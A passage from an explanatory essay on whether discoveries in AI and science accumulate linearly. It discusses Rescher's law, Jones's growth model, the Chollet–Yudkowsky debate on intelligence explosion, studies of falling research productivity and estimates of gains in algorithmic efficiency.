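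Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, derived the same law by assuming that the difficulty of problems varies over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. For example, a field might have ten problems at each level of difficulty and start with the easiest.

| Effort per problem | Total effort after solving all ten | Total problems solved |
|---|---|---|
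| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 11,110 | 40 |

Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort yields ten more solutions. The result doesn't depend much on researchers knowing which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field that works on 100 problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the last. As total effort rose from 200 to 1,000 units, the return on extra effort fell to about a quarter of its initial level, compared with the fifth predicted by the logarithmic law.

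Cotton-Barratt expects the law to break down near the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery is far more valuable than the next best. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of researchers with the number of first-rate contributors. It held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square root seemed to fit better. Returns also fluctuated a lot. AI may still be young enough for the square root to apply, which would change the shape of its count.

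### Price on quantity and quality

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, had already used a square root in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) to describe how a few authors write a large share of all papers. Among 100 authors, the 10 most prolific would write about half. He also suggested that the total number of scientists rises roughly as the square of the number of good ones. If the total doubles every 10 years, the number of good scientists doubles every 20. That growth is still exponential, so the cumulative count would curve upward.

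In his book, Rescher modelled the amount of work at lower grades of quality as powers of total output, such as the square root, and the amount of first-rate work as the logarithm of total output. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its last column uses base-10 logarithms to keep the numbers simple.

| Total output | Square root | Fourth root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
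| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 6 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 8 |

When output grows exponentially, only the last column rises in equal steps. Wagner-Döbler's data support the pattern that the amount of better work grows more slowly than the amount of lesser work. This could explain why the total of major insights would rise in a straight line while the total of minor ones curves upward, as in the earlier example of the significance threshold.

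According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher held that knowledge grows linearly when information grows exponentially. This law could end up being true by definition. If "knowledge" means only the very best information, and the standard for "best" rises as information accumulates, knowledge grows slowly partly because of the standard.

### Jones's growth equation

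The economist Charles Jones published a more flexible model in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the level of technology, which for AI could be algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers raises research output. Doubling L doubles output if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ = 0.5, because people duplicate one another's work.

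The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing technology affects further progress. Earlier advances make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. If φ is zero, the two effects cancel out.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g:

g = δ L^λ A^(φ−1)

For g to stay constant, L^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^(φ−1) falls. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, then L^λ grows at λn. If φ is below 1, A^(φ−1) falls at (1 − φ)g. Setting these equal gives:

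g = λn/(1 − φ)

Growth in A moves toward this rate from either side. If A grows faster than this rate, A^(φ−1) falls faster than L^λ rises, so growth slows, and the reverse happens if A grows more slowly. The table uses λ = 1 and a workforce that grows by 5 percent a year.

| φ | Long-run growth in A |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5% a year |
| 0 | 5% a year |
| 0.5 | 10% a year |
| 1 | Keeps accelerating |

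Even at φ = 0.5, where earlier advances help later research, A grows by a constant percentage only if the workforce keeps growing. The growth rate per researcher, which economists often use as a measure of research productivity, therefore falls. When effort grows steadily, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) equals the *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

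### A linear count can mean exponential progress

Jones's equation describes the level of technology, not the number of insights. A simple way to connect them is to suppose that each insight multiplies A by a fixed factor, m. After N insights, A has grown from its starting level, A₀, to A₀ × m^N. Solving for N gives:

N = log(A/A₀)/log m

If A grows exponentially at rate g, log A rises linearly, and so does N, by g/log m insights a year. Suppose g is 5 percent and each insight improves A by 10 percent. The field then finds about one insight every two years. After 80 years it has 42 insights, and A is 55 times its starting level even though insights arrived at a constant rate.

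Rescher's law also follows when λ = 1 and φ = 0. In that case, a researcher adds the same absolute amount to A each year. A 10 percent improvement is a larger amount when A is higher, so each insight takes 10 percent more effort than the last. Total effort then grows exponentially with N, so N grows with the logarithm of total effort.

Cotton-Barratt uses similar reasoning to connect two seemingly opposite trends. The cumulative number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing resources, while computer chips have improved exponentially. Both trends can follow from logarithmic returns if the gains from chip breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that each halve the cost of a chip together cut it to a quarter. He cautions that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason for the drug trend.

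The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that each insight improves A by the same factor. If later insights improve A by 5 percent each instead of 10, the same linear count means A grows about half as fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes improvements in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A short list of major insights could therefore miss most of what raises A.

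Capability is uncertain even if A is known. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency, has grown about tenfold a year. They say this could produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between.

Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cites computer chess, where ratings rose linearly for decades while computers and algorithms improved exponentially. But on the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in those odds.

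### When effort stops growing

Research effort can't grow exponentially forever. Price joked that science would eventually need two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog.

Suppose the workforce of the field with K = 40 and 5 percent growth stops growing. The field's total effort up to that point equals 20 years of work by a workforce of that size. After t more years, the total has grown by a factor of 1 + t/20, so the field has found 40 × log(1 + t/20) more insights. Over long periods, the number of insights grows with the logarithm of time.

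| Years after growth stops | New insights | Rate by then | New insights if growth had continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 1.3 a year | 20 |
| 20 | 28 | 1 a year | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.6 a year | 100 |
| 100 | 72 | 0.3 a year | 200 |

Under Rescher's law, the yield per researcher falls only as effort accumulates, so the slowdown is gentler than in the earlier example with a fixed 14-year halving time.

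A halt in growth could also distinguish between explanations that fit the same straight line. The table assumes each insight improves A by a fixed factor.

| Explanation | Count while effort grows exponentially | Count while effort stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Rescher's law, or φ below 1 | Straight line | Flattening curve |
| φ equal to 1 | Upward curve | Straight line |
| The count doesn't depend on effort | Straight line | Straight line |

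The last row could apply if, for example, compilers choose a similar number of insights from each decade. The test would take a long time because after ten years, Rescher's law predicts 16 insights instead of 20, and chance alone would make a count of 20 vary by about 4.5.

Comparing periods with different growth rates could be quicker. Under Rescher's law, the slope is Kn, so it depends on a field's growth rate, not its size. If AI's workforce grew by 5 percent a year in one period and 10 percent in another, the rate of discovery should eventually have been twice as high in the second. This works only if K and the significance threshold stayed the same.

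### Why the next insight costs more

At least four mechanisms could raise the cost of an insight.

| Mechanism | Why costs rise | What might lower them |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hanging fruit | People find the easiest ideas first | A new field with easy ideas left |
| Burden of knowledge | Newcomers have more to learn | Faster ways to learn |
| Duplicated work | Several people pursue the same discovery | Better coordination |
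| Crowding of attention | Researchers concentrate on one approach | More work on neglected approaches |

Rescher's version of the low-hanging fruit explanation concerns equipment. *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (Rescher 1996) compares science to exploring a space whose dimensions are physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and field strength. Scientists start with the conditions they can easily create, then need more powerful and expensive equipment to go further. The closest equivalent in AI is probably an idea that researchers can test only with a great deal of computation.

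The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones mentioned earlier) proposed a "burden of knowledge" explanation, in which people train for longer, specialise more narrowly and rely on larger teams as knowledge accumulates. Longer training can't explain much by itself. If it rises from 5 to 15 years of a 40-year career, the time left for research falls by less than 30 percent, far too little to explain a 32-fold rise in research effort per insight. Most of the effect would have to come from specialisation and the difficulty of coordinating teams.

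Duplicated work depends on how many people work at the same time rather than how much they already know. It can't produce a straight line on its own. With λ = 0.5 and no other obstacle, a workforce that doubles every 14 years doubles its yearly output every 28 years, so the count still curves upward, but more slowly.

Lu and colleagues argue that crowding matters because ten thousand researchers pursuing one approach don't explore ten thousand directions. If so, part of the growing effort needed per insight comes from how researchers divide their attention, and a field could reduce it by spreading its existing researchers across more approaches.

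### Why discovery might speed up

Ideas can also make further ideas easier to find. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled growth in which new ideas come from combining old ones. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. If a fixed share of new pairs were useful and researchers could test them all, discovery would accelerate without limit.

Researchers can't test every possible pair of ideas, however. If a field tests 1,000 pairs a year and one in 500 works, it finds two insights a year no matter how many pairs remain. Weitzman concluded that people's ability to develop ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth, not the supply of possible ideas. The count would still curve upward if testing capacity grew exponentially, unless the share of useful pairs fell just as fast.

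Better tools can also offset the rising difficulty of research. Suppose each insight makes the next one 10 percent harder, but also lets researchers work 5 percent faster. Each insight then takes 4.8 percent more research time than the last, instead of 10 percent, so the count still rises in a straight line, but about twice as steeply. If each insight makes researchers 10 percent faster, the two effects cancel out and the count curves upward as the workforce grows. With a larger gain, discovery accelerates even if the workforce stays the same size. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI systems able to improve AI software may pass the point where the two effects cancel out.

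### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's replies

François Chollet, who created the neural network software Keras, has argued that better tools won't accelerate progress. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* criticised the idea that AI could design better AI in a runaway loop. His main evidence was that scientists already improve their own tools, yet science progresses linearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

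| Chollet's premise | Yudkowsky's reply | Is it empirical? |
|---|---|---|
| Science improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools | Many processes have feedback loops, but some loops are vastly faster than others | Yes, but neither disputes it |
| Scientific progress is nevertheless linear | Broadly true recently, but an odd description of the past 10,000 years | Yes, once people agree on a measure |
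| Improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck | Intelligent agents often find ways around bottlenecks | Yes, case by case |
| Human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI | Much faster researchers would make much faster progress | Yes, and partly testable |
| As knowledge grows, researchers need more training and specialise more | People start from scratch, while machines can copy knowledge | Yes for people, less clear for machines |
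| Self-improving AI will face the same limits as science | Limits on human groups may not apply to a single, unified machine | Yes, but the evidence is only starting to arrive |

Chollet argued that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky mostly accepted that recent science has progressed linearly, but blamed human bureaucracies. He objected more strongly to Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, citing world economic output as a counterexample.

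That is a good counterexample to the broader claim, but it doesn't show that discoveries are speeding up. If each discovery raises output by a similar percentage, a steady stream of discoveries produces exponential economic growth. Population and investment have also contributed to that growth. Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), another response to Chollet, says that progress has become much faster as the economy has come to depend on information. These claims are about different quantities, so they could all be right.

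*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had earlier tried to show with a simulation why progress is linear. The simulated field had 100 possible discoveries, each of which had a random impact and required a random amount of effort between 0 and 100 units. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 units of effort to put into the best discoveries left. On average, the first achieved 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this an exponential decline and argued that exponentially growing resources would cancel it out, leaving progress linear.

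The numbers fit a square root much better. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, while a square root starting from 801 gives 1,133 and 1,387 for the next two. With an exponential decline, the third researcher would have added only 120 instead of 246. So in this simulation, exponential growth in the number of researchers would make total impact curve upward until the good discoveries started to run out. To get a straight line, Chollet would have needed the effort per discovery to vary over several orders of magnitude, as in Cotton-Barratt's derivation. He did say that he chose the distributions because he had no data.

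Chollet offered another explanation in *François Chollet*, an AI Podcast interview. He thinks effort adjusts to keep progress linear because people expect linear progress, much as a market adjusts supply. AI's recent history fits this poorly, since researchers joined the field in large numbers after its greatest successes rather than to make up for a slowdown.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a similar argument by the philosopher David Thorstad compares progress to liquid leaving a bottle, where the narrow neck limits the flow. Yudkowsky answered that people often get around such limits, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. His example shows that bottlenecks needn't be permanent, but it provides little evidence about how long each one lasts.

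The disagreement about brains is easier to test. Yudkowsky guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research at most 5-fold, while researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might speed it up 50-fold. He gave no measurements, but researchers could check his guess about computers by comparing teams with different amounts of computing power.

Even if returns were truly logarithmic, progress could still accelerate dramatically. If the field with K = 40 suddenly increased its effective effort 50-fold, then resumed its 5 percent growth, it would find about 50 insights in the first year instead of two. The rate would gradually return to two a year, but by then the field would have gained about 156 extra insights, or 78 years' worth at the old pace. A long history of linear progress under steadily growing effort is therefore weak evidence about what a sudden jump in effort would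 do.

Chollet's last premise, that self-improving AI will face the same limits as science, is the hardest to assess. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. But checking who won a game of Go is almost instant, while testing a new AI method may take weeks of expensive training.

He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, as evidence that human groups combine their abilities badly. This supports his view that a unified machine could avoid some of the inefficiency of teamwork, though its experiments would still take time and resources. Genewein and colleagues note that AI research has only just begun to be automated, and that nobody knows when such obstacles would slow it down.

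## Evidence on whether ideas are getting harder to find

If a growing field produces insights at a constant rate, each insight takes more effort than the last. Economists have looked for this increase in industries whose output is easier to measure than AI's, and other researchers have looked for it in the scientific literature.

### Chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared how fast technologies improve with how much research goes into improving them. They define research productivity as:

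research productivity = yearly growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers, or roughly how many such people the money could hire. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research when these workers earn $50,000, and later spends $400 million a year when they earn $100,000. Its effective number of researchers rises from 2,000 to 4,000. If the company's product improves by 10 percent a year in both periods, its research productivity has halved.

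Their 2017 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, gives these figures:

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold | 7 years |
| Corn yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 5-fold | Down 12-fold | 11 years |
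| Cotton yields (with crop protection) | 1969–2009 | Up 1.7-fold | Up 1.7-fold | None |
| Heart disease deaths (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold | 10 years |
| US economy | Since the 1930s | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold | 13 years |

Computer chips are the clearest case of ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. That multiple depends on which companies' research is counted, ranging from 8 under the narrowest industry-wide definition to 26 under the broadest.

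Corn research became less productive because research effort rose and yields grew more slowly. Cotton research, however, became more productive by the measure from Bloom and colleagues that includes work on pesticides and herbicides.

New drugs are the closest parallel to a list of insights, because Bloom and colleagues counted them one by one instead of measuring percentage growth. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend, although 2014 and 2015 were unusually good years, while research effort grew by about 6 percent a year. The number of drugs approved per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level in 2014. As with a list of insights, a minor drug counts as much as a major one.

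Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder. In cancer research, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. The same pattern could occur in a young field like AI.

They also studied publicly traded US companies, measuring output as growth in sales, market value or employment. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the sample, by roughly 10 percent a year on average. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, because sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research, and companies often grow more slowly as they get bigger.

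### What falling research productivity means

Bloom and colleagues considered the objection that a study of existing products would miss the gains from moving to new ones. For example, research on steam engines may yield less and less, but then someone invents the electric motor, and later the semiconductor. The equivalent in AI would be to measure progress on one kind of neural network and leave out the invention of the next.

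"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" answers that new product lines should show up in the growth of the whole economy. US productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold. Research productivity has fallen fast enough, on average, that the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. The paper acknowledges that research on new product lines could still be as productive as ever if all the extra research went into improving existing products. It considers this unlikely, because it's hard to explain why a growing country would never put more people to work on new products.

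Equitable Growth's short commentary *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. If chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three million-fold. By 2014, each effective researcher was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, even though research productivity measured by percentage growth had fallen 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For a count of insights, percentage growth is the right benchmark if each insight improves the technology by about the same percentage.

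The halving times mainly reflect how quickly a field has expanded, not how difficult it is, because when output grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises. Research productivity halved every 10 years for chips and every 13 years for the economy as a whole. But each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in density for chips, and only about a third of a doubling in productivity for the whole economy. Chip research has much better returns, and its research productivity fell quickly because companies put so much money into it. If AI insights arrived at a constant rate while AI papers doubled every eight years, research productivity in AI would also halve every eight years, but that wouldn't mean AI was a harder field than chips.

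The calculation also doesn't show what caused the decline. Bloom and colleagues mention that companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower measured productivity even if good ideas were as plentiful as before. Duplicated work would have a similar effect, though they argue that allowing for it would make the decline smaller, not remove it.

### Concepts in paper titles

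A second approach is to count the ideas that scientists write about. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, took the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, some from as early as the 1880s. She removed general words such as "study" and "method" and treated each remaining phrase as a concept, so "mass-energy equivalence" counts as a different concept from "mass" or "energy".

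More papers contain more phrases, so Milojević took the same amount of text from each period, 10,000 phrases or about 3,000 articles, and counted how many different phrases it contained. The method is sensitive enough to reveal small errors in the data. For example, a strange jump in astronomy's breadth in 1963 came from 46 medical articles from *The Lancet* that a database had filed under an astronomy journal.

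The number of papers published each year grew exponentially, to a hundred to a thousand times its starting level, while a field's breadth, measured by the number of different concepts per sample, grew only by a factor of a few. Milojević concludes that fields expand "on linear scales". The two measures often moved separately. The number of physics papers fell fivefold during the Second World War, but the field's breadth did not shrink, and physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when the number of papers published each year was flat. By 2009 its breadth was growing more slowly than at any time in the previous 50 years.

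This result doesn't directly support linear accumulation, because Milojević's measure differs from N(t). N(t) is cumulative, so it never drops an insight. Milojević's measure counts the concepts in each sample separately, so a concept that scientists stop writing about disappears from it, and one they keep using counts again in every period. A field could find new ideas at a constant rate and keep the same breadth if it dropped old topics equally fast.

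The measure also has a ceiling, because 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. In a field with 10,000 equally common concepts, a sample would contain about 6,300 of them. With ten times as many concepts, it would contain about 9,500, only about 50% more. Milojević found that larger samples gave similar trends, which suggests that the ceiling didn't distort her results much. But if the number of concepts had grown a hundredfold, the measure could not have grown in proportion.

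Even the straight line is uncertain, because an exponential curve would look similar. If breadth tripled over a century, a straight line would reach 2 times the starting level at the halfway point, and an exponential curve would reach 1.7 times. Milojević picked out periods of faster and slower growth by eye, and some of them depend on her choice of journals. The breadth of physics seems not to grow in the first decades of the twentieth century, when relativity and quantum mechanics transformed the field, because her physics data include only American journals and most of the founders of those theories published in Europe.

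### Comparing Nobel-winning discoveries

Asking scientists to compare discoveries avoids some of these problems. In their 2018 article *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen reported a survey in which scientists saw pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and chose the more important one. They scored each decade by how often its discoveries were chosen. Physicists favoured work from the 1910s to the 1930s, while in chemistry and medicine the later decades scored slightly higher. Collison and Nielsen concluded that major breakthroughs had been arriving at a nearly constant rate despite huge growth in the number of scientists.

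The survey can't establish the rate of important discoveries, though. The Nobel committees award about one prize per field each year, so the number of winners would stay flat even if important work became ten times as common. The survey compares the quality of the winning discoveries instead. It also ended with the 1980s, because the committees had honoured very few later discoveries. Older work has also had more time to become famous.

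### The disruption index

Citations offer another way to look for a decline. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. They used the disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index is (F − B)/(F + B + R). If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both it and its references, and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. It ranges from 1, when all the later papers cite only the paper, to −1, when they all cite both.

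Park and colleagues calculated the index for almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) traced the decline to errors in the databases. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Suppose 10 percent of older papers score 1 this way and the rest score zero, for an average of 0.10. If better record-keeping cuts that share to 2 percent, the average drops to 0.02 even though science hasn't changed.

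A bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with perfect scores from Park and colleagues' charts of the scores, but not from their averages. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents only shrank. They also checked a random sample of perfect scorers with no listed references, and found that 93 percent of the papers and 98 percent of the patents did have references in the original document. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same, and the average score fell almost exactly as it had in the real data.

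Their case is weaker because they couldn't see the reference lists in Web of Science, the main database for papers, so they removed every paper with a perfect score, including any whose score was correct. They checked references in a different database, where 22 percent of papers had perfect scores, compared with 4 percent in Web of Science. That second database may have worse records. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains statistically significant when they exclude papers and patents with no references.

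Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised a separate problem, which they call citation inflation. Reference lists have grown longer, so later papers are more likely to cite at least one of a paper's sources. If this raises R in the example from 2 to 12, the index falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Together the two criticisms make the index poor evidence of a decline in science, although the case for a decline in patents is somewhat stronger.

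Even if average disruptiveness really declined, the number of major discoveries could have stayed steady. Park and colleagues reported that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents remained roughly constant. If a field publishes ten highly disruptive papers every year while its annual output grows from 1,000 papers to 10,000, their share falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and average disruptiveness is likely to fall too.

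### Benchmark scores in AI

In his 2020 thesis *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, Tamay Besiroglu applied an economic growth model to machine learning, measuring output by record benchmark scores. He found sharply diminishing returns to adding researchers. His data predate ChatGPT and reasoning models, so the thesis is now mainly of historical interest.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a more recent but much cruder comparison, between yearly spending on AI research and development and gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain in the top score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper treats this as evidence of diminishing returns.

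But no one can score more than 100 percent on an exam, so the gains have to shrink eventually. A model that starts at 60 percent and halves its errors every year will gain 20 points, then 10, then 5, even though its errors fall at a constant rate. Algorithmic efficiency has no built-in maximum, which makes it a better measure of output.

### Exhaustion after each breakthrough

Lu and colleagues found bursts of new nouns in computer science papers after AlexNet and the transformer. They argue that part of the problem is crowding, because a successful approach draws researchers away from everything else and so reduces the variety that the next breakthrough would need.

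Their main evidence for this crowding is a Gini coefficient, which economists usually use to measure income inequality. It runs from 0, when every item has an equal share, to nearly 1, when one item has almost everything. Lu and colleagues picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unequally papers were spread across them. For example, four keywords that appear in 1, 2, 3 and 4 papers have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, and four that appear in 1, 1, 3 and 5 papers have one of 0.35. In computer science, the coefficient stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. The coefficient for citations also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

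The rise is probably real. Lu and colleagues got the same result with five or fifteen keywords per abstract, and the field had grown rapidly before 2017 without a similar rise. But it doesn't show that AI itself has become narrower. The figure covers all of computer science, and AI's share of the papers went from 40 percent to over 55 percent in the same years. When one subfield makes up a larger share of a discipline, its common words appear more often, even if its researchers are working on as many different problems as before.

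Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas disappear. Their standard for an idea is ten papers a year for two consecutive years. A noun that fails to meet it three years in a row counts as dead, though it can come back later. The number of active ideas is the number that have ever met the standard, minus the dead ones. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this number for each period and found that each breakthrough raised the level at which the curve flattens. Later in each period, the number of active ideas fell below the curve. The drop was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer, and they see the start of another since large language models took off in 2022.

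### Testing the exhaustion claim

New nouns are a doubtful way to identify new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science abstracts long before 2017, so a search for new nouns would probably miss the two ideas that matter most to the study. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they used whole phrases. Using phrases helps with cases like "attention mechanism", but it still gives every phrase equal weight.

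The decline they report after each burst is also a decline in a share, the number of new ideas in a year divided by the number of all ideas in regular use that year. If a field adds 100 new ideas when 1,000 are in use, and later adds 150 when 3,000 are in use, the share halves from 10 percent to 5 percent while the number of new ideas per year rises by half. The share can therefore fall while the rate of discovery stays constant or rises.

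Three breakthroughs are weak evidence for a cycle. Three drops of random size would come in increasing order one time in six. The curves add little evidence because each has six adjustable parameters and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly figures, so a close fit there would be almost automatic. Lu and colleagues also treated everything after 2017 as one period instead of fitting a separate curve for the years since 2022, so the data contain two completed cycles at most.

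Lu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules such as proteins. The number of new ideas there rose and fell twice. The first wave came with cryo-electron microscopy, a way to image frozen molecules in fine detail, and the second with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This makes it less likely that the bursts are limited to computer science. However, the second wave produced fewer new ideas than the first. The number of active ideas still grew strongly, because researchers returned to old problems that AlphaFold had made solvable. A third rise began in 2024, and Lu and colleagues say it has no established explanation.

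Their claim that mid-career researchers are the most likely to move into AI also has a problem. The likelihood peaks at an academic age of 31.8, but they define academic age as years since first publication, so the peak falls almost 32 years into a career. AI may most strongly attract senior researchers, who have more freedom to change direction.

Lu and colleagues caution that too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about large language models. They count a noun as an idea for 2024 only if at least ten papers also use it in 2025, but their copy of the database dates from December 2025, before it could have indexed all of that year's papers. Some of the latest downturn may therefore disappear as the missing papers are added.

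## What new ideas have added, measured in computation saved

A list gives every insight the same weight. The alternative is to weight each idea by how much computation it saves, or how much it improves algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 900 units of computation to train now will take 300 next year and 100 the year after, with no loss of performance.

Savings are easier to combine when expressed as doublings of efficiency, because doublings can be added. An idea that halves the computation needed counts as one doubling, and an idea that cuts it to an eighth counts as three. Together they cut it to a sixteenth, or four doublings, as long as neither interferes with the other. It no longer matters whether a list has backpropagation as one entry or six, because the total saving is the same.

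### Estimates for AI since 2012

In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites their study.

Language models seem to have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs. It estimated that efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly threefold a year and 22,000-fold in total.

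Most benchmarks soon become so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They placed models and benchmarks on a single scale, where a model scores 50 percent on any benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then used the scale to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given capability was falling. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) presents the results alongside the older estimate.

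| Estimate for language models | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, using least squares | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

The ranges are very wide, partly because developers often don't publish how much computation they used. Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from that one comparison would have efficiency rising 244-million-fold in a year.

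Other errors bias the estimate upward. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who led both studies, calls this objection potentially devastating. His best guess is still a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

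The capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line on Ho and colleagues' scale, by about 0.55 points a year, which is similar to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same growth is exponential when measured by task length, meaning how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. An extra 0.55 points corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in task length. The record for the best model can never fall, so a straight line fits easily here too.

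### Savings from data

Some of the measured gain comes from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths and programming data. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, but Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008. Few people want that skill, but the computation saved still depends on which kind of performance researchers measure.

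Dwarkesh Patel and Han tested data and training recipes separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data cut the computation needed 12-fold, while newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

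Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The combined saving from two ideas can therefore be smaller than the product of their separate savings. Patel and Han also caution that careful filtering probably helps small models most, because large ones can learn from much messier text.

Better data counts as an insight if developers got it through a new idea, such as a program that learns to predict which web pages will improve a model. The Median Group's definition excludes gains from a bigger budget, such as paying for more text.

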